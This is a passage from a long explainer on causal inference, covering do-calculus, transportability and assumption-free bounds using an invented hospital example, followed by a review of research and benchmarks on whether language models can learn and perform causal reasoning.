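| Don't treat | No | 24% |

Patients with the same order have the same mix of severity whether or not the machine made a mistake, so within each order we can fairly compare those who got the drug with those who didn't. Each order applies to half of all patients, so we average the two death rates equally. This gives (37 + 13)/2 = 25% with the drug and (56 + 24)/2 = 40% without it, again the right answers. An order to treat leads to the drug 90% of the time, so ordering treatment for everyone would give a death rate of 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 40 = 26.5%. Ordering it for no one would give 38.5%. In the raw data, ordering treatment looks harmful, because 38.9% of patients die after an order to treat and 22.9% after an order not to.

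This is front-door adjustment. With x for the order and z for the drug received, the formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z | x) Σ P(y | z, x′) P(x′)

where the outer sum runs over z and the inner one over both possible orders x′. It requires that the order affects death only through the drug, and that severity plays no part in the machine's mistakes. If nurses caught more of the mistakes for severe patients, the calculation would fail.

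An instrumental variable offers another way to work out an action's effect when a hidden cause influences both the action and the outcome. It shifts the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. In one of the invented stories that Leban and colleagues use to test AI systems, the instrument is a subsidy that encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. How easily water passes through the subsoil affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion, but economists can't observe it.

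Suppose that 60% of farms irrigate where there is a subsidy and 20% where there isn't, and that erosion averages 3.2 tons per hectare with the subsidy and 2.4 without it. The subsidy then raises irrigation by 40 percentage points and erosion by 0.8 tons per hectare. If irrigation causes the same extra erosion on every farm, that amount must be 0.8/0.4 = 2 tons per hectare.

Without the equal-effects assumption, and if the subsidy never discourages anyone from irrigating, the 2 tons are the average effect only for farms that irrigate because of the subsidy. Farms that would irrigate anyway could have very different soil, and so a different effect. Xia and colleagues therefore list the instrument diagram among those that do not identify the average effect without further assumptions.

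### One set of rules for every diagram

Instead of looking for a new trick for each diagram, we can use the do-calculus, which Pearl introduced in 1995. It has three rules for rewriting an expression that contains do, and the diagram determines when each one applies:

- **Ignore an observation** if it carries no further information about the outcome, given what we have already set and seen.
- **Swap doing for seeing** if the action and the outcome have no remaining connection except through the action's own effects.
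- **Ignore an action** if it can't affect the outcome, given what we have already set and seen.

The hospital calculation removed an action by replacing P(z | do(x)) with P(z), and it replaced do(x) with an observed x within each level of severity. If applying the rules repeatedly removes every do, the resulting formula uses only observational data.

*Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012) proves that whenever a diagram and the full observational distribution identify an effect, some sequence of the rules of do-calculus derives its formula. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, proved the same for effects within a subgroup, such as patients over 60. So if no sequence works, the effect isn't identifiable. The rules also work in cases where intuition fails. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a diagram in which neither back-door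 nor front-door adjustment works, but four lines of do-calculus give the effect as a ratio of two adjusted quantities.

The guarantee does not extend to data split across datasets that each cover only some of the variables. For such data, a failed derivation does not prove that an answer is impossible. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) give an example with four observed variables in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*. One dataset covers only X and Z, another only X and T, and a third only Z and W. Together with the diagram, these datasets determine how W and T vary together, but the answer cannot be derived using do-calculus and the ordinary rules of probability. The paper also confirms that the older completeness results still hold for the problems they covered.

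In the original hospital, the effect of treatment on death cannot be worked out from observation alone, even with the correct diagram. The diagram has an arrow from treatment to death and a hidden cause of both. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with this diagram and identical observations, but the outcome has probability 5/8 under the intervention in one model and 1/4 in the other.

### Carrying an effect to another setting

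Even a perfect experiment measures an effect in one place at one time. Transportability is the question of when we can use it somewhere else. In Pearl's example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles, measure the effect of a treatment for each age group, and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If age is the only relevant difference, they can keep the effects by age and reweight them by New York's ages:

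P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The star marks New York, and z is age. The hospital's figures could be applied to another hospital in the same way. If only 20% of cases there were severe, treating everyone would give a death rate of 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%, and treating no one would give 28%. Treatment would save 12 lives per hundred patients, compared with 15 at the first hospital.

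But reweighting by any variable that differs between two populations can make the estimate worse. Suppose the second hospital has the same patients as the first but labels 80% of them severe, perhaps because insurers pay more for severe cases. Reweighting by the label would give a death rate of 34% if everyone were treated, when the true rate is still 25%. Pearl's example is language skills, which differ between the two cities and correlate with age but don't affect the outcome. If the ages are the same in both cities, the Los Angeles result should be used without reweighting.

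The data on the label look the same whether the patients or the labelling habits differ, so somebody has to specify which of them differs. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim devised diagrams for this, which mark each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two places. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) proves that the do-calculus is also complete for deciding whether experimental results from one place can be used to work out effects in the other.

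The assumption that a mechanism stays the same can be hard to check. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) examines hospital records in which a patient's true physiology is hidden and each site tests and treats patients differently. These records are not enough to determine whether the same physiology leads to the same outcomes at every site. A model that predicts well at several hospitals could have learned the biology, the local habits of care, or both.

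Changing policy in one place raises the same problem as moving between places. In the inflation example, the mark would go on the line for how people form their expectations, while the effect of surprise inflation carries over to the new policy.

### What remains when identification fails

Even without the severity column, the hospital's records limit what the death rate could be if everyone were treated. Out of every thousand patients, 500 were treated, and 185 of those died. Treating everyone wouldn't change the care these 500 received, so the same 185 deaths would still happen. We don't know what would happen to the other 500. If they all survived, the total would stay at 185, and if they all died, it would be 685. The death rate would therefore be between 18.5% and 68.5%.

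If no one had been treated, the 120 deaths among the untreated patients would still have occurred, and between 0 and 500 of the treated patients would have died, so the death rate would have been between 12% and 62%. If everyone had been treated, it would have been between 18.5% and 68.5%. Treating everyone instead of no one could therefore prevent as many as 43.5 deaths per hundred patients or cause as many as 56.5.

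These bounds are assumption-free. When both the treatment and the outcome are yes-or-no, the range for the effect is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero. We see only one of each patient's two possible outcomes, and the missing ones could always be such that the treatment has no effect on average. So observational records alone, from any hospital, cannot establish whether a treatment helps on average.

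A larger sample reduces only the uncertainty that comes from chance. With 1,000 patients, the 37% death rate among the treated could be off by about four points by chance. With a million patients, that margin shrinks to about a tenth of a point, but the ranges stay 50 points wide because it is still unknown how the untreated half would have fared with the treatment, or the treated half without it.

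Xia and colleagues find such ranges by training two neural causal models. Both follow a given diagram and fit the same records, but one is trained to make the predicted effect as low as possible and the other to make it as high as possible. If the two predictions match, the effect is identifiable and their shared prediction is its value. If they differ, the effect isn't identifiable. With unlimited data and perfect training, this test is correct for every diagram. A bigger network might estimate the ends of the range more accurately, but it can't narrow the range itself.

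Outside knowledge can. The table shows what different additions would do for the hospital:

| What we add to the records | Deaths if everyone is treated | Deaths if no one is treated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.5–68.5% | 12–62% |
| Doctors tend to treat the sicker patients | 18.5–37% | 24–62% |
| The treatment never kills anyone who would survive without it | 18.5–30.5% | 30.5–62% |
| An accurate record of severity, the only confounder | 25% | 40% |
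| A coin-toss experiment on 1,000 patients | about 21–29% | about 36–44% |

Doctors could tell us whether they tend to treat the sicker patients. If they do, the untreated patients would die at a rate of at most 37% if they were treated, which rules out the worst cases. We still can't tell whether the treatment helps, because 37% and 24% are both possible. If we assume that the treatment never kills anyone, we have assumed the direction of its effect rather than learned it from the data.

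Differences in how often doctors treat their patients can also narrow the range of possible effects. If chance decides which doctor a patient sees, and one doctor treats 95% of her patients, then her records alone narrow the death rate if everyone were treated to a range of five percentage points. This works only if the choice of doctor affects survival solely through whether the patient is treated. Park and Lee use data from other settings to derive bounds on how well an action will work in a new one, which lets them discard some actions before anybody tries them. Their performance guarantee holds only if those bounds are valid.

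The experiment in the last row depends least on assumptions about how the disease works. Assigning treatment by coin flip makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average in every respect, including those nobody thought to record. The experiment's ranges come only from chance, so they narrow as more patients take part. For deciding whether to treat everyone or no one, those 1,000 patients are more useful than a million ordinary records that leave out severity.

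## Can a model learn cause and effect from text it only reads?

According to the causal hierarchy theorem, observations alone almost never determine the effect of an action. Language models train on observational data such as hospital statistics, but also on reports of drug trials, repair manuals and arguments about why prices rose. Whether the theorem's limit applies to them depends on whether reading about an experiment counts as observation.

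### Pearl's argument

Several years before ChatGPT, Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, argued that the learning systems of the time could not answer questions about actions nobody had tried. The argument has four steps:

1. Questions about seeing, acting and what might have been form three levels, the layers of the causal hierarchy.
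2. Information from one level can't answer questions at a higher level. Sales records, for example, can't tell a shop what will happen if it doubles its prices, because customers may react differently from how they did when prices rose in the past.
3. Deep learning systems fit observed data, so they have information only from the lowest level.
4. They start without any causal assumptions that could fill the gap.

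If all four steps hold, changing the training objective helps no more than adding data does. A system that optimises any property of the observed data, "however noble or sophisticated", has the same limits as ordinary curve fitting.

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, the philosopher Justin Tiehen (2026) illustrates the argument with church records from Murcia, Spain. Between 1600 and 1836, rain was 71% more likely on a given day if people at the local church had prayed for it within the past month. The economists who studied the records think droughts explain this, because people pray during droughts and long dry spells in that region tend to end in rain. A model fitted to the records could use prayers to forecast rain, but it couldn't predict whether an extra prayer would cause any.

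A person who had only those records would have the same problem, and a program would avoid it if its designers gave it the right causal diagram, so Pearl's argument isn't an objection to computers in general. Tiehen assumes Pearl's conclusion and argues that language models therefore can't understand beliefs or desires either, since we understand these partly by what they cause.

For a language model, the doubtful step is the claim that the training data contain only observations.

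### Experiments in the training text

Tiehen had himself described the problem with that step in an undated conference poster, *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*. Pearl once proposed a "mini-Turing test", in which a machine hears a simple story and answers questions about the causes in it as well as a three-year-old could. Tiehen points out that nobody can see a causal relation directly, but the words people use to describe one are as visible as any others. A model can learn which statements about causes tend to follow a given story, just as it learns which adjectives tend to follow a noun, and the underdetermination argument doesn't rule that out.

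Pearl came to agree. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), he said of ChatGPT that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and that text can contain information from the higher levels. He had tried the model on one of his own puzzles, in which two soldiers fire at a prisoner on a captain's signal and either shot would kill. He asked what would have happened if the first soldier had not fired. After some prompting, ChatGPT answered that the prisoner would still have died, because the second soldier would have fired.

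Text is observational data for a model, which has no influence on what people write and learns only which words tend to follow which. But some of that text reports the results of interventions. If the invented hospital ran its coin-toss experiment and published the death rates of 25% with treatment and 40% without, a model could learn the treatment's effect by reading the article.

It could also learn the wrong lesson from the same library. Suppose 90 documents repeat the hospital's raw figures and 10 report the experiment. A model that matches this text will complete the sentence "Patients who get the treatment die at a rate of" with 37% nine times out of ten. If the sentence starts with "In the randomised trial", it will give 25%. Both completions accurately predict what people wrote, but only the second is a good guide to whom to treat. A model can therefore have the experiment's result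 in its training data and still not use it when someone asks for a decision.

Pearl still objected that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own, so after solving the firing-squad puzzle it would need the same prompting again for a puzzle about inoculations with the same structure. In a later interview, summarised in *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, he called the output of language models a "salad of rumors" and said that learning from causal models in human writing is different from learning causality from data. Tiehen similarly objects in a poster that a model that passes the mini-Turing test this way depends entirely on people who can act and imagine, and who then write about it.

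The same is true of most of what people know about medicine. Pearl compared the models to students whose teachers had learned from books. The important question for safety is whether the model's predictions about actions are right, and borrowed predictions can be. Pearl's claim about the inoculation puzzle matters more, because a model that can't apply what it has read to a new case will fail on any case nobody has written about.

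### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, the best-known defence of the sceptical view, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) accept that text contains causal facts and explain how a model could use them without reasoning causally. Their example is a real correlation of 0.79 between how much chocolate a country eats and how many Nobel laureates it has per 10 million people. Wealth probably explains both.

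In their simplified version, each country tosses three fair coins, the first of which stands for wealth. A country eats a lot of chocolate if the first and second coins come up heads, and it has many laureates if the first and third do. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate have many laureates, because their first coin must have come up heads. If a decree made every country eat a lot of chocolate, only a quarter would have many laureates, the same share as among all countries now.

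Data on chocolate and prizes can't show this, but a text that describes the causal diagram can. A reader who learns that no arrow runs from chocolate to prizes needs only the overall share, a quarter, to answer the question about the decree. Zečević and colleagues call the process that generates such texts a meta structural causal model. Observing this process, without intervening in it, is enough to answer questions about interventions in another system.

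They conjecture that a language model answers causal questions correctly only because the facts appeared in its training data and repeating them reduced the training error. To prove this, they would have to find the relevant facts in the training data, show that answering with those facts best reduced the error, and show that models give those answers. They consider the first two tasks infeasible in practice and test only the third.

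One test had 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right, two other models of the time got 50% and 20%, and always answering "yes" would have scored 75%. GPT-4 got all of them right, though the researchers warn that it may have seen the questions in training. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 also got all of them right, but it may have copied the pattern of the examples.

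The researchers got a clearer result from a smaller test, which asked about chains of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-3 got none of the six questions right without examples, and GPT-4 got all six. Because these things were invented, GPT-4 must have applied a general pattern about causes to new names instead of repeating a fact about them. This is the kind of transfer that Pearl doubted, though in a very simple case. If we count the general pattern itself as a recited fact, then anyone who learned it from a textbook is also only reciting.

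Zečević and colleagues also write that a model counts as causal for a given question if it gives the right answer about the intervention, wherever that answer came from. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that language models "cannot be causal". They are more convincing when they warn that a model trained on many kinds of text will learn false causal claims along with true ones. Encyclopedias are mostly right that higher places are colder, but nothing guarantees that other texts are as accurate.

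Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini on drawings of imaginary cells that trigger or block one another. The philosopher David Lewis popularized these diagrams. The chatbots identified what the researchers consider the correct causes, even in cases that philosophers dispute. But philosophers have written about such diagrams for decades, so it is hard to know how much of this success comes from training on those discussions.

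### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

Reading can also teach a method for finding causes that nobody has described. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed this in their 2023 paper *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. Their simplest task has five variables, A to E, and the causal links between them change every round. The agent first gets enough moves to set each variable once and see how the others change. Then it must make one named variable as large as possible.

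During training, the agents took no actions but learned to predict the moves of an expert program, which set each variable in turn, worked out the diagram and chose the best action. D never influenced E in the training rounds, though the two could correlate through a common cause. In the test rounds, the strongest influence on E ran through D, and the agents had to act for themselves. They came close to the highest possible reward. Their choices matched the best strategy more often than they matched four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations and two on single results from the experiments.

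In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each round. The agents learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when that combination had never appeared in training.

This is consistent with Pearl's hierarchy, because the new causal information came from the agents' own experiments during the test. In a follow-up, watching without intervening was not enough. The agents had learned passively how to use results to choose a good action. They could learn this from records because the expert's choices depended only on the goal and on results that the agents could also see. The doctors in the invented hospital, by contrast, based their choices on a severity that was missing from the records.

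Explanations helped a lot in more complex tasks. In one, the agent sees coloured, textured shapes and gets a reward for picking the one that is unique along a hidden dimension, such as shape. It can change an object with a magic wand to test which dimension counts. During training, the agents also had to predict short explanations, such as that an object was correct because it was uniquely square. Agents trained without this extra task learned less readily.

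In another experiment, the training data could not show which feature earned the reward, because the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once. When tested with no object unique in all three, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape, and those with explanations about texture chose by texture. The explanations gave the agents a basis for choosing that the data lacked, but wrong explanations would have done the same, since the agents followed whichever explanation they had learned to predict.

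Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They described the odd-one-out task in words and put four examples in the prompt. Across these examples, only two of the three dimensions were ever correct. Chinchilla could then experiment and choose correctly when the third dimension was the correct one, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had picked the examples that worked best on the two familiar dimensions, so the result shows only what the model could do with a good prompt.

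They concluded that data from an experiment are still experimental when somebody reads about the experiment instead of running it. They acknowledged that their causal diagrams were small and had no loops, that the agents could choose from only a few possible experiments, and that the training data contained unlimited expert experiments. They expect agents that also train by acting to develop more robust strategies, and they still regard confounding as a serious problem for passive learners.

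### When correlations and experiments disagree

A prompt can contain correlations and experimental results that point in opposite directions. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) studied which of them a model follows. Xun trained small transformers with 25.7 million parameters on artificial worlds of five to twelve variables, written in a notation of 41 symbols. In each example, the model gets a few records from one world and has to predict one variable, Y, if someone sets another variable, X, to a given value. Observational records show the variables as they happened to be, and interventional records show them after someone has set X.

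In all 50 test worlds, a hidden variable raises X and lowers Y. X and Y therefore correlate negatively, although raising X raises Y. Likewise, in the invented hospital, treated patients die more often even though the treatment helps.

Adding interventional training data did not fix the problem in Xun's experiment. Xun raised the share of this data from zero to 100% in steps, while keeping the records in the context observational. The model got the direction right in 50% of worlds with no interventional data, 20% to 40% at intermediate shares, and 40% with only interventional data. Its predicted effects more than doubled in size but still pointed the wrong way on average.

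This result is less surprising than it looks. With a hidden common cause and only observational records to go on, the right direction isn't in the evidence, so better training could not have taught the model to find it there. The mixed context is a fairer test, because it contains interventional records as well. Xun trained a separate model for each kind of context, always with 100% interventional questions:

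| Records in the context | Right direction | Almost no effect | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Both kinds | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Even a perfect reader of a few noisy interventional records would sometimes get the direction wrong. Xun reduced this error by averaging over eight sets of records for each question, but estimated that about 9% of worlds, or four or five in 50, would still come out reversed. The four reversals in the last row are therefore no more than chance would produce, while the 19 in the row above are far more.

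The model given both observational and interventional records had the evidence it needed but did not use it. Giving it twice as many interventional records made no difference. But when Xun removed the observational records from its context, without retraining it, the model predicted the direction of the effect correctly in seven of nine worlds. Its average predicted effect rose from −0.09 to 0.56 times the true effect.

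Nine worlds is a small sample, but two larger tests gave similar results. In one, Xun kept the layout of the observational records but replaced all their numbers with zeros. Across 33 worlds, the number of correct directions rose from 16 to 25 and reversals fell from nine to one. Records copied from an unrelated world did less harm than the real ones, with 21 correct. In the other test, the context held four interventional records and a varying number of observational ones. The model was right in 31 of 37 worlds with one observational record, 22 with two and 17 with four.

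Xun also traced the effect inside the network by copying activity from the run with zeros into the early layers, only at the positions of the observational records. This restored almost the entire predicted effect.

Xun explains this habit by pointing out that most pairs of variables in these worlds have no hidden common cause, so following the correlation usually gives the right answer. The habit grew stronger as training went on. Training on ordinary text might produce a similar habit, since correlations there are often a fair guide to causes, but Xun's experiments don't test that.

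A larger model didn't solve the problem. Given the mixed context, a model with 0.93 billion parameters produced reversals in 14 of the 44 worlds where it gave a readable answer (32%), compared with three of 50 (6%) when given interventional records alone. But it predicted almost no effect in most worlds, and even with interventional records alone it was right in only 14 of 50. Xun could not tell whether the model needed more training or different settings, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of scale in general.

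The 41 correct answers also need a qualification, because every training world had a positive effect and a model could do well by always predicting that Y goes up. Xun checked this with worlds from CLadder, a benchmark built on textbook causal models, where many effects are negative. The model trained on interventional records alone predicted the wrong direction in 24 of 27 worlds with a negative effect.

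Xun then retrained the models on worlds with positive and negative effects in random order. On worlds like its training worlds, the model with only interventional records predicted effects of the right sign and about three-quarters of the true size, so it can infer an effect's direction from the evidence. The model with both kinds of record predicted almost no effect. On CLadder, the tendency to answer "up" persisted, and Xun doesn't know why.

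None of these models was trained on English text, so their error rates don't carry over to commercial language models. But the study suggests an easy experiment for people who use commercial models. If a prompt contains both a hospital's raw records and the results of a trial, they can ask again without the raw records and compare the answers.

### A claimed proof of impossibility

Xun's models had the ability but did not always use it. In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) claim to prove that the usual methods can't produce it. Their task gives a model a list of which variables correlate and which are independent, then asks whether a causal claim holds in every causal diagram that fits the list. They argue that neither fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) nor examples in a prompt can teach a model to tell apart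 diagrams that generate very similar data.

Their "kernel obstruction" theorem applies to predictors that turn each text into a fixed set of numerical features and score it by a weighted sum. If two answers to the same question are very similar as texts, their scores can't differ by much:

score of right answer − score of wrong answer ≤ B × κ × √(2δ)

Here B limits the size of the weights, κ limits the size of the features, and δ measures how different the two texts are, with 0 meaning they are identical. For example, if B is 10, κ is 1 and δ is 0.0002, the scores can differ by at most 0.2. For the scores to differ by 1 with the same κ and δ, B would have to be at least 50.

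The inequality is correct, but it supports a much weaker claim than the one in the paper's title, because it covers only predictors with fixed features and bounded weights. Roy and Parbhoo treat fine-tuned language models as such predictors by using the lazy training approximation, in which a network's features hardly change as it learns. The inequality does not apply to a network that learns new features for the task.

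The limit also tightens slowly as the number of variables grows. In the paper, δ is inversely proportional to the square of that number, so the largest possible difference in scores is inversely proportional to the number itself. Going from 6 variables to 24 cuts the largest difference to a quarter, and weights four times as large would offset this.

The proof also doesn't involve anything specific to causes. It applies equally to a long contract followed by a right or wrong one-word answer to a question about it. Language models regularly answer such questions correctly, so the bound can't be as restrictive in practice as the paper suggests.

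The paper's main illustration wrongly describes a chain, V1 → V2 → V3, and a fork, V1 ← V2 → V3, as not Markov equivalent. The panel of lights showed that they are equivalent, and an appendix to the same paper treats such a pair as equivalent. No predictor could therefore use a list of correlations to tell them apart. None needs to, because the task is to judge whether a claim holds in every diagram that fits the list, so the same list and claim always have the same right answer.

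Roy and Parbhoo's remedy is a separate program that prompts the model with small questions, such as whether V3 would change if somebody set V1, instead of asking it which diagram is correct. The program then uses the answers to update the probabilities of the candidate diagrams by Bayes' rule. This raised the score of one model, GLM-5.1, from 34 to 93 out of 100 on an existing benchmark called Corr2Cause.

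But nobody sets V1 in any real system. The model answers from the same list of correlations as before, so the procedure adds no information about the world. Its guarantee assumes that the model answers questions about interventions correctly more than half the time, which is much of what the procedure was meant to achieve. If the list fits both the chain and the fork, the model has no basis for deciding whether V3 would change.

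The guarantee also understates how many questions are needed. With eight candidate diagrams and a model that errs once in 1,000 answers, the paper's formula gives a success rate above 99% after a single yes-or-no question. But one answer can only divide eight equally likely candidates into two groups. The proof sketch assumes that every answer counts against all the wrong diagrams, when it counts only against those that predict a different answer.

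Finally, the paper reports that the remedy's advantage over fine-tuning grows with the size of the diagram. The evidence comes from a new benchmark of 18,000 questions with 7 to 24 variables, and the right answer to every question is "no". A program that always answered "no" would score 100%, while the best version of the remedy scores 83%. The benchmark therefore measures only how often a method wrongly accepts a causal claim, not whether it can recognise a true one.

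### Networks trained on simulated interventions

Researchers can train a model on simulated interventions rather than rely on it to pick up causal reasoning from text. Two systems from 2025 do this. Xun describes Do-PFN (Robertson and colleagues) as predicting the outcomes of interventions from observational records in its context, and CausalPFN (Balazadeh and colleagues) as estimating average treatment effects.

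In the general method, a computer generates many artificial causal models. For each one, it simulates ordinary records and the result of an intervention. A network then learns to predict that result from the records. After training, a user can give the network records from a real hospital and get an estimate in one pass, without choosing an adjustment formula.

The network still needs causal assumptions, and it gets them from the simulations. CausalPFN assumes ignorability, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, nothing else affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare. If the invented hospital records severity, this assumption is true, and a well-trained network should find that treating everyone instead of no one prevents 15 deaths per hundred patients. If severity isn't recorded, the assumption is false, and the network would treat the raw difference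 in death rates as the effect of treatment, reporting 13 extra deaths per hundred.

Simulations can include hidden confounders too, but then a network's answer depends on how common they are. Suppose a network trains on simulated copies of the two hospitals, whose records match even though the treatment saves lives in one and causes deaths in the other. Its answer for those records will depend on how often each hospital appears in the simulations.

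A network that minimises its average error will blend the two possibilities in the proportions it met in training:

| Share of simulated hospitals where treatment saves lives | Forecast if everyone is treated | Forecast if no one is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 27.4% | 36.8% |
| 20% | 34.6% | 27.2% |

The first network would recommend treatment and the second would recommend against it, although both had read the same records. The recommendation changes when the share passes about 46%. More records from the real hospital would not change either network's recommendation, because both kinds of simulated hospital fit those records equally well.

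## How well do current language models reason about cause and effect?

A language model can pick up causal facts and methods from text, but how well it uses them depends on the task. With the invented hospital, we could ask a model to do four different things:

- Recall a causal fact, such as a drug's effect that it has read about in a trial report.
- Compute with a given causal diagram, for example by using the death rates by severity to work out how many patients would die if everyone got the treatment.
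- Judge identifiability, by recognising that the records can't show whether the treatment helps if nobody wrote down severity.
- Predict a new experiment, such as the coin-toss trial, before anybody runs it.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, and many published scores mix them.

### Recalling facts and reading them

Current models know so many causal facts that researchers often try to write tests that models can't answer from memory. In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,145 passages that each describe a cause and its effect. They asked three strong models about each pair of events without the passage, and kept only the pairs for which all three reported no causal link, so that a model has to find the answer in the text.

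Each passage comes with three multiple-choice questions. In one example, a patient's blocked coronary artery goes untreated for four hours. The questions ask what cut off the blood supply to his heart, what will happen if doctors reopen the artery, and whether less heart muscle would have died if they had found the blockage at the first screening. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20%.

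| | Cause given in the passage | Result of a new action | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |

Both models date from 2025. They identify a stated cause almost as well as people do, but do much worse than people at working out the effect of a change. Including worked examples in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's last two scores to 84.7% and 77.5%.

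Models may make some of these errors because they recall general knowledge instead of using the passage. When the smaller Gemini 3 Flash was wrong about what would have happened otherwise, it chose a claim with no support in the passage about half the time. Li and colleagues traced information flow inside a small open model and found that it used the relevant sentences less on the two harder kinds of question. They suspect it relied on its general knowledge instead. Marking the relevant sentences in the prompt raised accuracy by 2.5 to 4.6 points.

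The gap between models and people is probably smaller on ordinary passages. Li and colleagues used GPT-5 as one of three models to select the pairs, so the test contains only cases where GPT-5's own knowledge favored the wrong answer.

People also make systematic mistakes about causes. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave four older models a task that 48 people had done in an earlier study. Two independent causes, such as high urbanisation and low interest in religion, could each produce the same effect. People tended to think one cause was more likely when the other was present, although nothing in the description linked them. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided this mistake. But none of the models fully followed the rule that, once the effect has occurred, finding one cause makes the other less likely and ruling one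 out makes the other more likely.

### Computing with a given diagram

The best-known test of causal calculation is CLadder, a program released in 2023 that generates yes-or-no questions from small causal diagrams. Each question describes a diagram in words, lists some probabilities and asks, for example, whether a treatment would raise the chance of recovery. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions and gave them to successive OpenAI models. Some of these models can also reason in writing before they answer:

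| Model | Direct answer | With medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | – |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 71.0% | – |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 75.6% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so the best scores have gone from a little above chance to nearly perfect in three years. Clarke and colleagues argue that this is not good evidence of causal reasoning, because CLadder's questions contain patterns that reveal the answers. A model can answer many questions about a treatment's effect by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question is about an increase or a decrease. They trained a random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, on features such as these two probabilities and the presence of certain words. It got 87% right without using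 the causal diagram.

Clarke and colleagues then deleted parts of CLadder's questions. Removing the background and the diagram lowered five leading models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Irrelevant words also affected GPT-5.2's answers. It answered one question correctly every time, but got it wrong almost every time when "hard-working" was changed to "working". Because CLadder's questions have been public since 2023, Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned its patterns during training.

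The deletions show a weakness in CLadder, but they don't show that the models can't calculate. Leban and colleagues note that CLadder supplies the probabilities needed to identify the answer. A competent reader could often guess the missing diagram from those numbers. The small loss of accuracy therefore shows mainly that CLadder doesn't test whether a model can choose the right formula. Some questions can also be answered without their probabilities, because in many of CLadder's stories the effect always has the same direction.

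Some of Clarke and colleagues' own results are hard to explain by learned patterns alone:

- In the questions on collider bias, the wording alone determines the answer. The random forest gets all of them right, but GPT-5.2 with reasoning gets 58.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 69.7%. Models that had learned CLadder's patterns thoroughly should do much better.
- On counterfactual questions with fixed rules instead of probabilities, the random forest scores 48.6%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scores 94.0%. There may be cues that the forest's features miss, but nobody has identified them.
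- Reasoning before answering raises GPT-5.5's overall score by 13 points. The model has the same training in both cases, so exposure to CLadder can't account for the whole score unless the model also needs written reasoning to use the patterns.

Clarke and colleagues also tested OpenAI's models and four small open models on CounterBench, a newer set of counterfactual questions about abstract variables, and asked for one-word answers. These models all scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where chance is 50%. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 50.3%. The random forest scored 79.1%, and small models scored 59% to 72% after training on 4,000 CLadder questions.

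This result is puzzling because, if OpenAI's models had learned CLadder's patterns the way the small models did, some of that skill should have carried over too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also have surprisingly similar scores on formal questions, given how much they differ elsewhere. A problem with the prompt or the answer format could produce such uniform scores, so the test is worth repeating with full written answers and with models from other companies. The random forest's success suggests that CounterBench has surface patterns of its own.

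Scores have also risen on Corr2Cause, the benchmark that Roy and Parbhoo used. Models scored close to chance when it appeared in 2023. GLM-5.1 has since scored 93 out of 100 with the help of Roy and Parbhoo's program.

Another way to rule out memorised answers is to make up the causal system. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) write each system as a short computer program with meaningless variable names. The model is given the whole program and has to predict the value of every variable after an intervention. One wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was right 90% of the time with one variable, 23% with five and 5% with ten.

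Occasional errors could account for most of that fall. A model that got each variable right 74% of the time, independently of the others, would score 22% with five variables and 5% with ten. Long chains of effects are therefore risky for any model that makes occasional errors, even though the results don't point to a size at which causal reasoning suddenly breaks down. GPT-5.5 averaged 44.7% on the nonsense systems and 60.9% on systems with medical names, across one to ten variables and with counterfactual questions included. Training on similar systems raised the score of a model with only three billion parameters from 14.7% to 39.2% on the nonsense systems.

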